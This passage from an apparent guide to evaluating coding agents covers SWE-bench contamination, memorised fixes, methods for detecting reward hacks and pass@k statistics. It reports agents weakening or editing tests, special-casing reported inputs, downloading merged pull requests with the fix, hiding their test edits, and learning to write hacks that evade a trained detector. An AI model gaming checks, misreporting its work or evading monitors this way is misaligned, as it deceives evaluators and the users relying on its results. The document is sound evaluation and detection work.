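One example is django-11451, which concerns a Django login function that queries the database even when it has no username. GPT-5 gave the task's ID and part of the issue's title. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and produced the new condition, including a check for a missing password that the hint had not mentioned. OpenAI describes the answer as the exact human fix, but the model put the check in a different place:

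```python
# GPT-5.2 put the new check here
if username is None:
    username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
# the developer put it here
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The difference in position matters on sites where people log in with something other than a username, such as an email address. The two existing lines fetch that address when `username` is empty. GPT-5.2's version would stop before fetching it, so some logins would fail. The model had labelled its diff as approximate, and in an actual attempt it could have read the file and corrected the position.

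The other published examples vary in how strongly they suggest that a model remembered the fix. Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of django-11099 and returned the whole fix with the correct line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted code, including a comment, that the fix for astropy-13236 removed. That code was in the project before the fix, so quoting it shows that the model remembered astropy's source code but is weaker evidence that it remembered the fix.

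The probe measures what a persistent questioner who knows the answer can extract from a model. An agent working on a task gets no such prompting, so it may not use everything the probe extracts. OpenAI also didn't publish the number of contaminated tasks for each model, so we can't tell from the probe how many points of a model's score come from memory.

### How memory raises a score twice

Besides the fix itself, a model can remember names that strict tests require but the issue doesn't mention. The tests for django-14725 require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly requested in the issue description. During the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did add it in version 4.1, after the base commit. GPT-5.2's comment showed that it remembered the change, but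 it could have written the same patch without mentioning the later release.

Two models can write correct patches equally often and still get different scores because of such remembered names. Suppose both write correct patches for 80% of tasks, and 10% of their wrong patches pass the tests. If strict tests reject 15% of the first model's correct patches, it scores 70%. If the second model reproduces enough names from training that the tests reject only 5% of its correct patches, it scores 78%.

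### Naming the faulty file without seeing the project

Other researchers have looked for memory by withholding information that a programmer would need. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked for the path of a file to change. OpenAI's o3 did best on Verified, with 76%. Some issues mention a path, so the researchers also counted only those without paths or import statements:

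| Source of the tasks | Files o3 named correctly |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70% |
| The rest of the original SWE-bench | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 47% |

A developer who knows Django well could guess many of these files, and o3 found half of the files for newer issues. The high score on Verified therefore reflects knowledge of the projects as well as any memory of the tasks. The seven-point lead over the rest of SWE-bench could come from Verified's clearer descriptions. The larger drop on newer issues is better evidence of memory, though those issues may also concern less familiar parts of the code.

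Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, compared Verified with BeetleBox, another set of issues from popular projects, and with SWE-rebench, which keeps adding new tasks. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet depend heavily on what counts as a correct answer:

| What the model had to name | Verified | BeetleBox | SWE-rebench, January 2025 | SWE-rebench, September 2025 |
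|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every edited file, from the issue alone | 63% | 12% | 19% | 8% |
| At least one edited file, from the issue alone | 71% | 45% | 39% | 30% |
| At least one edited file, with a list of all files | 82% | 60% | 82% | 70% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the gap is widest. But naming every file is harder when a fix changes more of them, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that. When naming one file is enough and the model can see the list, the January tasks are no harder than Verified's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher on them, 87% against 84%. The middle row still shows a large gap, which could come from memory of the tasks or from better knowledge of the 12 projects in SWE-bench.

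Exact wording is more specific evidence of memorization than a file name. Liang and colleagues also gave models the code just before each changed passage in Verified, with no bug report, and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one passage of the human fix word for word in 31.6% of tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 12.1%. Many of the fixes are only a line or two long, so some of these matches may be good guesses rather than memorized text.

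### Comparing old tasks with new ones

If memory raises scores, models should do worse on bugs fixed after their training data ends. According to *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), the original SWE-bench paper reported no link between a task's date and its difficulty. But the best model in the original paper solved under 5% of the tasks, so a difference would have been hard to detect. For later models, the benchmark has hardly any new tasks, because 94% of its issues predate the training cutoffs of the most common models. Newer tasks collected elsewhere may be harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

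Wu and colleagues make the comparison within Verified. They first test whether a model has seen a project by giving it the beginnings of code snippets that recur in that project but are rare elsewhere. If the model produces more exact completions than chance would explain, the project was probably in its training data. They count a task as contaminated if the model appears to have seen the project and the human fix was still in the project's code at the training cutoff.

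For most of the leading entries, this leaves 174 of the 500 tasks. The top ten scores fell by 5.2% to 11.8% of their original values. The best entry, Trae with Doubao-Seed, fell from 78.8% to 74.7%. Losses exceeded 20% on tasks estimated to take one to four hours, but only about 25 of those remained. Trae solved 9 of its 25, and solving two more would have brought it almost back to its original rate.

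The remaining tasks may also be harder. Their fixes had disappeared from the code by the cutoff, often because developers had rewritten it, and code that needs frequent rewriting may be difficult to repair. The method also doesn't check whether a model learned these fixes from the old pull requests, which would distort the estimate in the opposite direction than harder tasks would.

The loss shrank from 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for a 2025 model. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise better and that the benchmark still shows real trends. Part of the decrease probably follows from higher scores alone, since a model that solves most tasks of both kinds can't have a large gap between them.

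Having a fix in the training data does not guarantee that an agent will use it. The ten leading entries all failed 30 tasks whose fixes Wu and colleagues had classed as seen. In 16 of these, the agents looked for the bug in the wrong place.

### Disguising the project

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the old bugs but made the projects hard to recognise. They reworded the issue, reordered functions, rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did, and replaced the project's own names, so Django's `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`. Their software translated the agent's edits back before grading.

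| Model | Original project | Disguised project |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other models, changing the names caused most of the drop in performance, while rewording the issue had almost no effect. On django-11999, an agent took 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same patch both times.

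Odd names could make any project harder, since `Query` is more informative about the code than `Ledger`. To check for this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and its score stayed at 17.27%. However, a loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The number of actions the model took is better evidence. It rose by 76% on Verified but only 8% on the new tasks, so the original names evidently helped the model navigate familiar projects. That help may come from general knowledge of Django rather than memory of the particular fix.

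### What is known about SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's probe also found contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but the cases were much rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete human fix word for word. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro in July because of broken tasks. The probe predates the models that set the records on Pro, and those models may have seen more of the benchmark's public tasks.

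Anthropic found signs of memorized fixes in Pro, Verified and Multilingual when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. It used a Claude model as an auditor to compare every patch with the human fix and estimate the probability that the patch came from memory. The auditor looked for distinctive comments and for matches where other solutions were possible, and discounted overlap that any competent programmer would produce. If the auditor flagged even one attempt by any model, Anthropic dropped that task for all models.

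At Anthropic's reference setting, removing the flagged tasks cut each benchmark by 8% to 15% and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concludes that memory does not explain the improvement. The comparison is less informative about how much memory raises both models' scores. Anthropic also notes that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder flagged tasks, which the older models failed.

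Comparing a model's patch with the developer's fix can't establish whether the model remembered the fix, for reasons that Wu and colleagues give. A model may work out the same fix from the issue, or remember the idea and write it differently, and a long run of edits and tests can change the final diff. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, compared 204 passing patches with the human fixes and found that 44 shared no lines with them. It reports no strong evidence that models remembered the fixes but does not rule it out.

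Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's filtering without the list of flagged tasks. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* makes this complaint about Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reported a score of 64.3% on the full benchmark and said only that Opus 4.7 still beat Opus 4.6 when the flagged tasks were excluded. That doesn't help a reader compare Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5.

### Keeping answers out of training data

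Continually refreshed benchmarks such as SWE-rebench and SWE-bench Live use issues newer than the models. Those issues stay new only until the next models are trained, and a fair comparison needs tasks newer than every model in it. The batches are also small. SWE-rebench's September 2025 batch had 50 tasks, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Chen and colleagues add that the batches cover a limited range of issues.

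Private code offers longer protection. For Pro's public tasks, Deng and colleagues relied on copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. OpenAI and Anthropic found signs that models remembered some of it, which suggests that the licences did not keep all of it out of the training data, though these projects may still be less exposed than Django.

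OpenAI recommends password-protecting published benchmarks and marking them with canary strings, unusual pieces of text that let developers find and remove the files before training. Neither measure covers the original project, whose code still contains the fix.

Newly written tasks keep models from relying on remembered fixes only if the solutions are new too. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), experts wrote new descriptions and grading criteria, but the reference code was already public. Even tasks written from scratch, like DeepSWE's, can enter training data once published.

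### Whether recall is cheating

Researchers disagree on how to count a remembered fix. Ludwig and colleagues counted it as a shortcut, like a fix copied from the web. OpenAI compares contamination to giving students the questions and answers before an exam, which places the fault with whoever handed out the answers. Anthropic also treats remembered fixes as a measurement flaw and removes the affected tasks, but does not call the behaviour cheating.

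An agent can obey a rule against opening GitHub, but it may have no reliable way to tell a fix it remembers from one it has worked out. Liang and colleagues note that models also learn general coding patterns from training, which is a legitimate source of skill. Knowing where Django keeps its login code helps anyone who works on Django, but it is of little use on a company's private software. A pass that depends on remembering one fix is weak evidence that the model can fix bugs it has never seen.

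Some attempts involve both memory and skill. On one task, Mythos Preview wrote and tested its own solution, and only then seemed to recall the developers' fix. The patch it submitted contained their exact helper functions. Anthropic's filter is designed to exclude tasks like this, even though the model had apparently found a solution without the remembered code.

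## Deciding whether a pass was hacked

Suppose an address book displays people's initials, and a user reports that it crashes on the name Ada Lovelace when someone types two spaces between the words. The fault is in this function:

```python
def initials(name):
    return "".join(word[0] for word in name.split(" "))
```

The function cuts the name at every space and joins the first letters of the pieces. Two spaces in a row leave an empty piece between them, and the program crashes because that piece has no first letter. The developers' new test checks that the reported name gives `AL`. Three agents replace the faulty line, and all three pass:

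```python
# --- General repair ---
return "".join(word[0] for word in name.split())

# --- Special case ---
if name == "Ada  Lovelace":
    return "AL"
return "".join(word[0] for word in name.split(" "))

# --- Copy of the human fix ---
# The 2016 address import left tabs in some names.
words = name.replace("\t", " ").split(" ")
return "".join(word[0] for word in words if word)
```

| Evidence | General repair | Special case | Copy |
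|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Diff | Works for any number of spaces and differs from the human fix | Contains the name from the issue; other names with two spaces still crash | Matches the human fix, including a comment about an import that the issue doesn't mention |
| Trajectory | The agent reproduces the crash and tries other names | The agent looks for the cause and gives up, or never looks | The agent downloads the merged pull request, or does nothing unusual because it remembers the fix |

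The copied code repairs the bug, unlike the special case, but neither pass is evidence that the agent can fix bugs. An evaluator can usually identify a special case from the diff alone. A copy can at most look suspicious in the diff, so the evaluator needs the trajectory to confirm it.

### Signs in the diff

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, describe one of the most detailed schemes for finding hacked solutions. They trained a small coding model at Microsoft Research and checked its runs on SWE-bench Verified. Their rules cover most of the signs that a diff can contain, along with the innocent explanations:

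| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An existing test is weaker, or the agent has marked it to be skipped | Broken code may now pass | The fix is supposed to change the behaviour that the old test required |
| Test settings differ | Some tests may no longer run | The change affects only how much the tests print, or it was already in the container |
| A condition contains a value from the issue | The patch may handle only the reported case | The bug really occurs only there, for example with one type of database |
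| New code catches every error and ignores it | The reported error may still occur unseen | The code catches one specific error, as the human fix may also do |
| No source file has changed | The agent has repaired nothing | The agent ran out of time, or a supposed test file is really part of the product |
| The patch contains details missing from the issue | The agent may have seen the human fix | The same code or wording already exists elsewhere in the project |

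In sympy-15809, for example, the human fix stops two functions from raising an error when they are called without arguments. The old test required that error, so an agent that rewrites the test is updating it, not weakening it. In tasks from the documentation tool Sphinx, about 200 of 220 diffs contained identical changes to installation and test settings. These changes came with the container, not from the agents.

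A special case can be less obvious than a name copied from the issue. One patch switched to a different way of computing a determinant once a matrix had five rows, the size at which the issue's example began to fail. That threshold looks like an ordinary design choice unless a reviewer compares it with the issue.

If an attempt passes without changing any source code, the evaluator should check the grading first. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the same code before the agent started, so they should still fail.

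### FrogNano's two stages

Kim and colleagues first flag suspicious trajectories, then judge separately whether they were hacked. The flagging step applies deliberately broad rules to the commands, their outputs, the diff and the agent's claims of success. It flagged 546 of 2,499 trajectories (22%).

Language models then judge each flagged trajectory, and the majority of three verdicts decides. Each model receives the issue, the human fix, the agent's patch, the suspicious commands and a list of the files that the hidden tests will replace. It must quote its evidence and can answer that a case is unclear. The models confirmed 31 cases, so about 94% of the flags were false alarms. No model checked the 1,953 unflagged trajectories, so a hack that matched none of the rules would go uncounted.

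The scheme has 17 categories with different roles in the verdict:

| Role | Categories |
|---|---|
| Counts as a hack and may change the score | Fetching the human fix from the web; copying it from later commits; obtaining the hidden tests and using them; weakening a test that the harness does not restore; skipping an existing test; changing how the tests run; special-casing the reported input; hiding the reported error |
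| Counts as a hack but normally can't change the score | Weakening a test that the harness restores; submitting only test changes; searching the project for the issue's number to find a hidden test |
| Only triggers a review | Downloading anything from a code-hosting site; looking at the project's history; editing a file that the hidden tests also edit |
| Goes into a separate record | Claiming unverified success; writing a test that can't fail; submitting nothing |

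The last group concerns honesty or ability more than the score. In scikit-learn-26194, an agent wrote a test checking that every threshold is at most 1 *or* at least 0, which is true of any number, when it should have written "and". Kim and colleagues record such a test but do not call it a hack, since it may be an honest mistake.

The most common confirmed hack was weakening a graded test, which had no effect on the score because the harness restores the developers' version before grading. About five of these cases were borderline. In those, the agent had replaced the expected value with an equally strict one that matched its own wrong fix, so it may simply have misunderstood the bug.

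Kim and colleagues call a hack effective if it could plausibly have changed the score. They label their worked example, django-14122, a confirmed effective hack. The agent downloaded the merged pull request from GitHub, which contained both the human fix and the hidden tests, then submitted the same code as the developers and passed. Restoring the test files can't stop an agent from copying a fix. This case contradicts their report that the harness and its infrastructure blocked every hack.

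The diff in that case would have looked harmless. The fix puts an existing loop under one new condition, which a competent programmer might also have done, and the agent kept the old comment that the developers had reworded. A reviewer could detect the copying only from the log of the download.

The paper also gives different rates of confirmed attempts. The 31 cases are 1.2% of the trajectories, but other passages give 2.5% and 3.07%, perhaps because the figures cover different sets of runs.

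### Detectors that read the patch or the logs

A detector that examines only the finished code can't find changes the agent made elsewhere. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) therefore used two checks on agents solving contest problems. GPT-4o read the submitted code for hard-coded answers, and a program compared digital fingerprints of the test files from before and after each run. The second check needs no judgement, but it can't show whether an edit was justified.

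Logs of commands and network traffic can provide further evidence that an agent looked up the fix. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, describes a monitor that checks the agent's commands, network connections, Git operations, opened and edited files, and final patch for patterns such as searching for the original pull request or opening a page with the merged change. During reinforcement learning, a match leads to a penalty.

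The monitor changed which passes the Qwen-Turbo model obtained. In this table, a clean pass is one in which the monitor found no suspicious pattern:

| Benchmark | All passes, trained without monitor | Clean passes, trained without monitor | All passes, trained with monitor | Clean passes, trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
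| Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

Training with the monitor lowered the model's usual score, which counts every pass, on all three benchmarks. But it greatly increased clean passes, with a gain of 28.5 points on Verified, so a leaderboard based on the usual score would rank the two models in the wrong order.

However, the same monitor both penalized hacks and measured them. If the model had learned a shortcut that matched none of the monitor's patterns, the monitor would have counted passes that used it as clean. The clean score of the model trained without the monitor may also understate its ability, since agents that look up a fix can often solve the task without it.

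### Model judges

A language model can read a whole trajectory and recognise a shortcut that no rule covers, but such judges have performed poorly in several tests. *BenchShield* (2026) reports on a judge that was given the task, the trajectory and the result, but no grader records. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the clean runs. Its average accuracy was 36.4%, worse than guessing, so these cases must have been unusually misleading.

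*BenchShield* attributes the failure to missing evidence. The trajectory records what the agent tried, but the judge also needs the grader's code to determine which attempts could affect the result, and the grading record to determine whether any did. Kim and colleagues give their judges part of this information by listing the files the harness will restore.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested judges on 517 trajectories with 54 kinds of hack. The best judge detected 45% of the hacks when it read one trajectory at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Judges too readily accepted trajectories in which the user had approved the work or the agent had described its shortcut. They also tended to classify stripped-down, useless implementations as poor engineering rather than hacks. False alarms were less of a problem, as the judges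 unanimously flagged only 3.5% of the clean trajectories.

Running the code can settle some questions that judges get wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had a model decide whether newly written tests would block a known hack, then ran the tests on both the human fix and the hack. Of the 61 "blocks" verdicts that these runs could check, only 31 were right. Fourteen of the tests rejected the human fix, and 16 accepted the hack.

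### Reading the agent's internal states

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise hacks while a model writes its code. The classifiers use the model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers it computes for every piece of text it reads or writes. One version scores each piece of text separately and averages the eight highest scores. This takes about three milliseconds and does not require another run of the model, but outside evaluators rarely have access to the internal states it needs.

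The experiment used the small model Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems, not replayed bug fixes. The model had up to three turns to write a solution, and in some runs it could also edit the visible tests. Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 trajectories, and GPT-5.4 labelled most of them from the final files and test results. A person checked 305 of the labels with a language model's help and agreed with 97% of them.

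They measured each detector by the chance that it gives a hacked attempt a higher score than a clean attempt at the same problem. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1:

| Evidence | Tests editable | Tests read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the test file | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| Changes to the test file and test values in the code | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B as a judge | 0.672 | 0.995 |
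| Internal states | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Internal states, test-file changes and test values | 0.996 | 0.999 |

Simple features of the final files did nearly as well as the internal states. The labels describe those same files, which favours any detector that reads the files. The experiment did not cover looked-up fixes, so it is unknown whether internal states would distinguish a copied patch from an original one.

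The original prompts told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary", so Jiang and colleagues repeated the read-only runs with a neutral prompt. Hacks fell from 22% of runs to 0.9% (37 of 4,000). When the tests were editable, removing the phrase did not reduce hacking. The detectors based on internal states caught between 70% and 87% of the 37 read-only hacks, at a threshold that had given 1% false alarms on the main test set.

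### Judging the act or the outcome

An act-based verdict depends on whether the agent did something it should not have done, such as editing a test. An outcome-based verdict depends on whether it gained a pass it did not deserve. Gomez's study shows how far apart the two can be. Eight models worked on nine contest problems whose official tests were known to be faulty, with four different sets of instructions. In 95 of the 1,440 runs, the agent edited the test files:

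| What an independent check found | Runs |
|---|---|
| The submitted solution was correct | 70 |
| The solution was wrong, but the edited tests passed it | 10 |
| The solution was wrong and didn't pass, or the case was undecidable | 15 |

Gomez's act-based rule counts all 95 as hacks, while an outcome-based rule would count only the 10. Gomez prefers the act-based rule because researchers can set it in advance and don't have to settle which solutions are correct. The rule also matches the written policy that some of the agents received, which prohibited editing tests whatever the result.

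The agent mentioned its edit to the tests in only 3 of the 95 submitted answers. A developer who received one of the other answers would not know that the tests had changed, so even an agent that corrected a faulty test may not deserve credit.

The rule for what counts as a hack affected the measured hacking rates much more than the main result, the percentage reduction in hacking. Agents hacked 23.6% of their runs without special instructions, and 5.3% when they had a policy against hacking and a tool for reporting faulty tests, a reduction of 78%. If test edits with correct solutions don't count as hacks, the rates are 15.3% and 3.6%, a reduction of 76%.

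Jiang and colleagues found that detectors work better when failed hacks are labelled as hacks too. In the runs with editable tests, only 333 of the 2,478 hacks succeeded, meaning that they passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Most detectors trained on only the successful hacks gave failed hacks lower scores than clean code, because their training data had labelled failed hacks as clean. Detectors trained on all attempts ranked the hacks correctly in about 95% to almost 100% of comparisons.

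A benchmark score needs correcting only for hacks that led to a pass. The number of attempted hacks is still worth reporting, because it indicates what the agent might do where no harness restores the tests. *The Verification Horizon* gives both figures. Without the monitor, 51.5% of Qwen-Turbo's runs on Verified triggered an alarm, and 41.4% both triggered one and passed.

### When reading the history is cheating

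Like developers, agents often read old commits when they look for a bug. In Superconductor's audit of its own benchmark, all 339 runs used Git commands, but the company judged only 49 contaminated. Kim and colleagues found that ordinary searches of the history caused the most false alarms when checking for leaked fixes.

Under their rule, an agent may read anything from before the base commit, even if the old code resembles the human fix. Reading a later commit counts as a hack if that commit concerns the same bug and influenced the submitted patch. A commit's date is the best evidence of whether it came before or after the base commit. If a commit appears in the ordinary log, without options that add other branches, that also shows it is older than the base commit.

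Issue numbers are a much less reliable guide to a commit's age. Before the agent in django-14122 downloaded the pull request, it had read an old commit that mentions bug report 14357. The higher number makes the commit look newer than the task, but Django numbers bug reports separately from pull requests, and the benchmark uses the pull-request numbers.

*The Verification Horizon* classifies searches of the commit history as suspicious, even though the later commits, which contained the fix, had already been removed. Such searches are therefore weak grounds for rejecting a pass. They occurred in 21% of the runs in one analysis, and those runs passed slightly less often than average (56.6% against 60.0%). Runs in which the agent retrieved solution files passed 72.3% of the time.

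### Finding hacks that nobody has listed

Rules and patterns find only the hacks that someone has thought of. The Qwen team updates its list during training by sampling recent runs, especially those that passed or set off the monitor. An AI agent reviews the sample for new shortcuts, and the team adds any that recur. The sample contains few failed runs that didn't set off the monitor, so the review will find few of the shortcuts in such runs.

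NIST had people confirm every successful case of cheating it reported, and warns that its review tool may have missed others. It recommends starting with an "overzealous" automatic reviewer and refining its instructions after people have examined the false alarms. If the reviewer starts out too cautious, people won't see the hacks it misses and can't use them to improve the instructions.

Inconsistent results can reveal a problem even without a description of the hack. The AI company Reflection looks for identical or very similar patches that received different grades (*BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT*, 2026). If one passes and the other fails, something besides the code may have affected the result, though the test could also be flaky. For its synthetic tasks, Reflection also has agents try to recover the removed code and use it to pass. A sudden jump in score on a single benchmark is another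 warning sign, and Poolside discovered the leaked history in SWE-Bench Pro this way.

A detector can stop working once developers use it in training. Jiang and colleagues penalised a model whenever a detector based on word frequencies suspected a hack. By step 240 the model wrote hacks with hardly any comments, and the detector gave 339 of 344 hacks a score below 0.5. The detector based on internal states, which was not used in that training run, still flagged 96%. Evaluators therefore need at least one check that the model's developers have not trained against.

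### A checking procedure

Before any of these checks, the evaluator should make sure that grading runs in a separate, clean environment that receives only the agent's patch. The remaining work can then go from cheap checks on every pass to expensive ones on a few:

1. **Screen the diff.** A program flags changes to existing tests and test settings, values copied from the issue, code that ignores errors, and submissions without a source change. At this stage a flag is only a reason to look further.

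2. **Compare the patch with the human fix.** Long matches, unusual comments and names missing from the issue suggest a copy, unless they already occur in the project. For a suspected special case, the evaluator should run both patches on new inputs, as PatchDiff does.

3. **Read the trajectory.** The reviewer looks for the source of any suspicious code and checks the date of every commit the agent read. In Cursor's audit, the reviewing model did not know whether the run had passed, so the result could not sway it. The grading record can come afterwards, to decide whether the act could have changed the score.

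4. **Run the task again in a sealed environment.** A second pass is evidence that the agent can solve the task without looking up the fix, though it may still remember it. A failure does not prove that the first pass was hacked, because results vary from run to run. The harness should also stop if the patch doesn't apply in full. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* describes a script that dropped the parts that didn't fit and ran the tests anyway.

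5. **Have a person check a sample.** The sample should include passes that no detector flagged, since otherwise nobody will learn what the detectors miss.

6. **Report the score with and without the suspect passes.** Readers also need to know which acts counted as hacks and how many passes a person checked.

Step 5 is necessary because even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. Let *h* be the share of passes that are hacked, *d* the share of hacked passes that the detector flags, and *f* the share of clean passes that it flags. The share of flags that are right is

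$$\frac{hd}{hd+(1-h)f}$$

If 2% of passes are hacked, and a detector flags 90% of the hacked passes and 5% of the clean ones, only 27% of the passes it flags are hacked.

A sample of the unflagged passes makes it possible to estimate the total. Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks, and the detectors flag 60 of the passes. People review all 60 and confirm 24 hacks. They also read 100 of the other 340 passes, chosen at random, and find 2 more. The estimated number of hacked passes is

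$$24+340\times\frac{2}{100}\approx 31$$

or about 8% of the passes. The estimate is rough, because finding 2 in 100 is compatible with anything from 2 to about 21 hacks among the 340.

The evaluator can remove the 24 confirmed hacks from the score in several ways:

| Treatment of the 24 hacked passes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 400 / 500 | 80.0% |
| Count them as failures | 376 / 500 | 75.2% |
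| Drop those tasks | 376 / 476 | 79.0% |
| Use the sealed reruns, if 15 of the 24 pass | 391 / 500 | 78.2% |

Counting hacks as failures is the strictest treatment and suits a benchmark whose instructions prohibited looking up fixes. Dropping the hacked tasks means each agent is scored on a different set of tasks, so two agents' scores are no longer comparable. The sealed reruns come closest to measuring ability, but if the evaluator reruns only the suspect tasks, any undetected hacks still count as passes. Rerunning the whole benchmark in the sealed environment avoids this but requires a second full evaluation.

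## Counting attempts

An agent may fail a task on one attempt and pass it on another with the same settings. Its score therefore depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows and how they count a mix of passes and failures.

### What counts as one attempt

People use the word "attempt" for three different things:

- **Independent runs.** This is the meaning used so far, in which no run has any memory of an earlier one.
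- **Revisions within a run.** The agent writes a patch, runs whatever tests it can see or has written, and improves the patch before submitting it.
- **Resubmissions.** The agent submits a patch, learns whether the hidden tests accepted it, and submits another.

A run counts as one attempt however often the agent revises its patch before submitting it, because revision is ordinary programming. Resubmitting is different because the agent can use the grader's verdict, which nobody has when fixing a new bug. For example, a hidden test might unexpectedly require zero pages for an empty search. An agent that learns its patch failed can try zero pages next and pass without understanding the bug any better.

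With enough resubmissions, an agent can find a passing patch by trial and error, much as GenProg searched for code that passed the tests used to grade it. The hidden tests then guide the search, so passing them is much weaker evidence that the patch is correct. The search is shorter if the harness also reveals which test failed or prints its error message.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes a related experiment on machine-learning tasks. In each round, a user who saw only a public score pressed the agent to raise it. Across 34 tasks and 13 agents, there were 403 runs in which the agent raised the public score through shortcuts that did not improve its results on a hidden evaluation, mostly by copying the public answers or training on them. Agents used these shortcuts earlier when the user applied more pressure.

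The usual statistics for repeated attempts apply only to independent runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that earlier attempts must leave nothing behind that could affect later ones, such as edited files or saved notes. Rerunning only the failed tasks and keeping any new passes also distorts the score, because it gives the agent two chances at each task, even if the result is reported as a single attempt.

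### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated attempts at a task: pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* pass. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the standard estimator for pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that presented OpenAI's early coding model Codex. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, added pass^k because such agents have to be reliable.

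Suppose an agent passes *c* of *n* attempts at a task. To estimate both measures, imagine drawing *k* of those *n* attempts at random:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction in the pass@k formula is the chance that all *k* chosen attempts fail, and the fraction in the pass^k formula is the chance that they all pass.

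Take a task that the agent passed in 3 of 10 runs. There are 45 ways to choose two runs. In 21 of them both runs failed, and in 3 both passed:

$$\text{pass@}2 = 1-\frac{21}{45}\approx 0.53,\qquad \text{pass}^2=\frac{3}{45}\approx 0.07$$

Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@2 directly from the observed pass rate gives a biased estimate. With the observed rate of 0.3, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. To see the bias, suppose there are two attempts and the true pass rate is one half, so the real pass@2 is 0.75. The shortcut gives 0 if neither attempt passes, 0.75 if one does and 1 if both do, which averages 0.625. The estimator gives 0, 1 and 1 in the same cases, which averages 0.75.

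For a whole benchmark, the evaluator calculates each measure task by task and then takes the average. The order matters, because agents with the same average pass rate can behave very differently. In this table, the first two agents are invented, and the others come from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, who ran open models repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified:

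| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym agent software | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 with the nano-agent software | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Real agents fall between the two invented ones. If DeepSWE-preview (a model, not the DeepSWE benchmark) had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. The measured values are much closer together because the model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

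The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. CodeAgentBench's *SWE-Bench-Pro agent results* (2026), a small leaderboard, gives each agent three attempts at 151 tasks. Its top three entries all use OpenAI's Codex agent software:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 28.9% | 37.7% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.0% | 36.4% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 33.8% | 26.5% |

GPT-5.3 Codex ranks first if one pass in three attempts is enough and last if all three must pass. The differences are only six and nine tasks, so chance could have produced part of the reversal. The scores are also about half those the Amazon researchers measured for GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 on the full public set, so they are weak evidence of the models' absolute ability.

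pass@k is the more useful measure if someone can cheaply recognise a good patch among several. pass^k matters more if the agent works unattended. The best agents can be inconsistent in other kinds of software work too. On the code questions, test-writing and refactoring tasks of *SWE Atlas*, the best configurations lost 30% to 50% of their score when all three attempts had to pass.

### Attempts to first success

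Another way to measure competence is to count how many attempts an agent needs before it first passes a task. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, the expected number is

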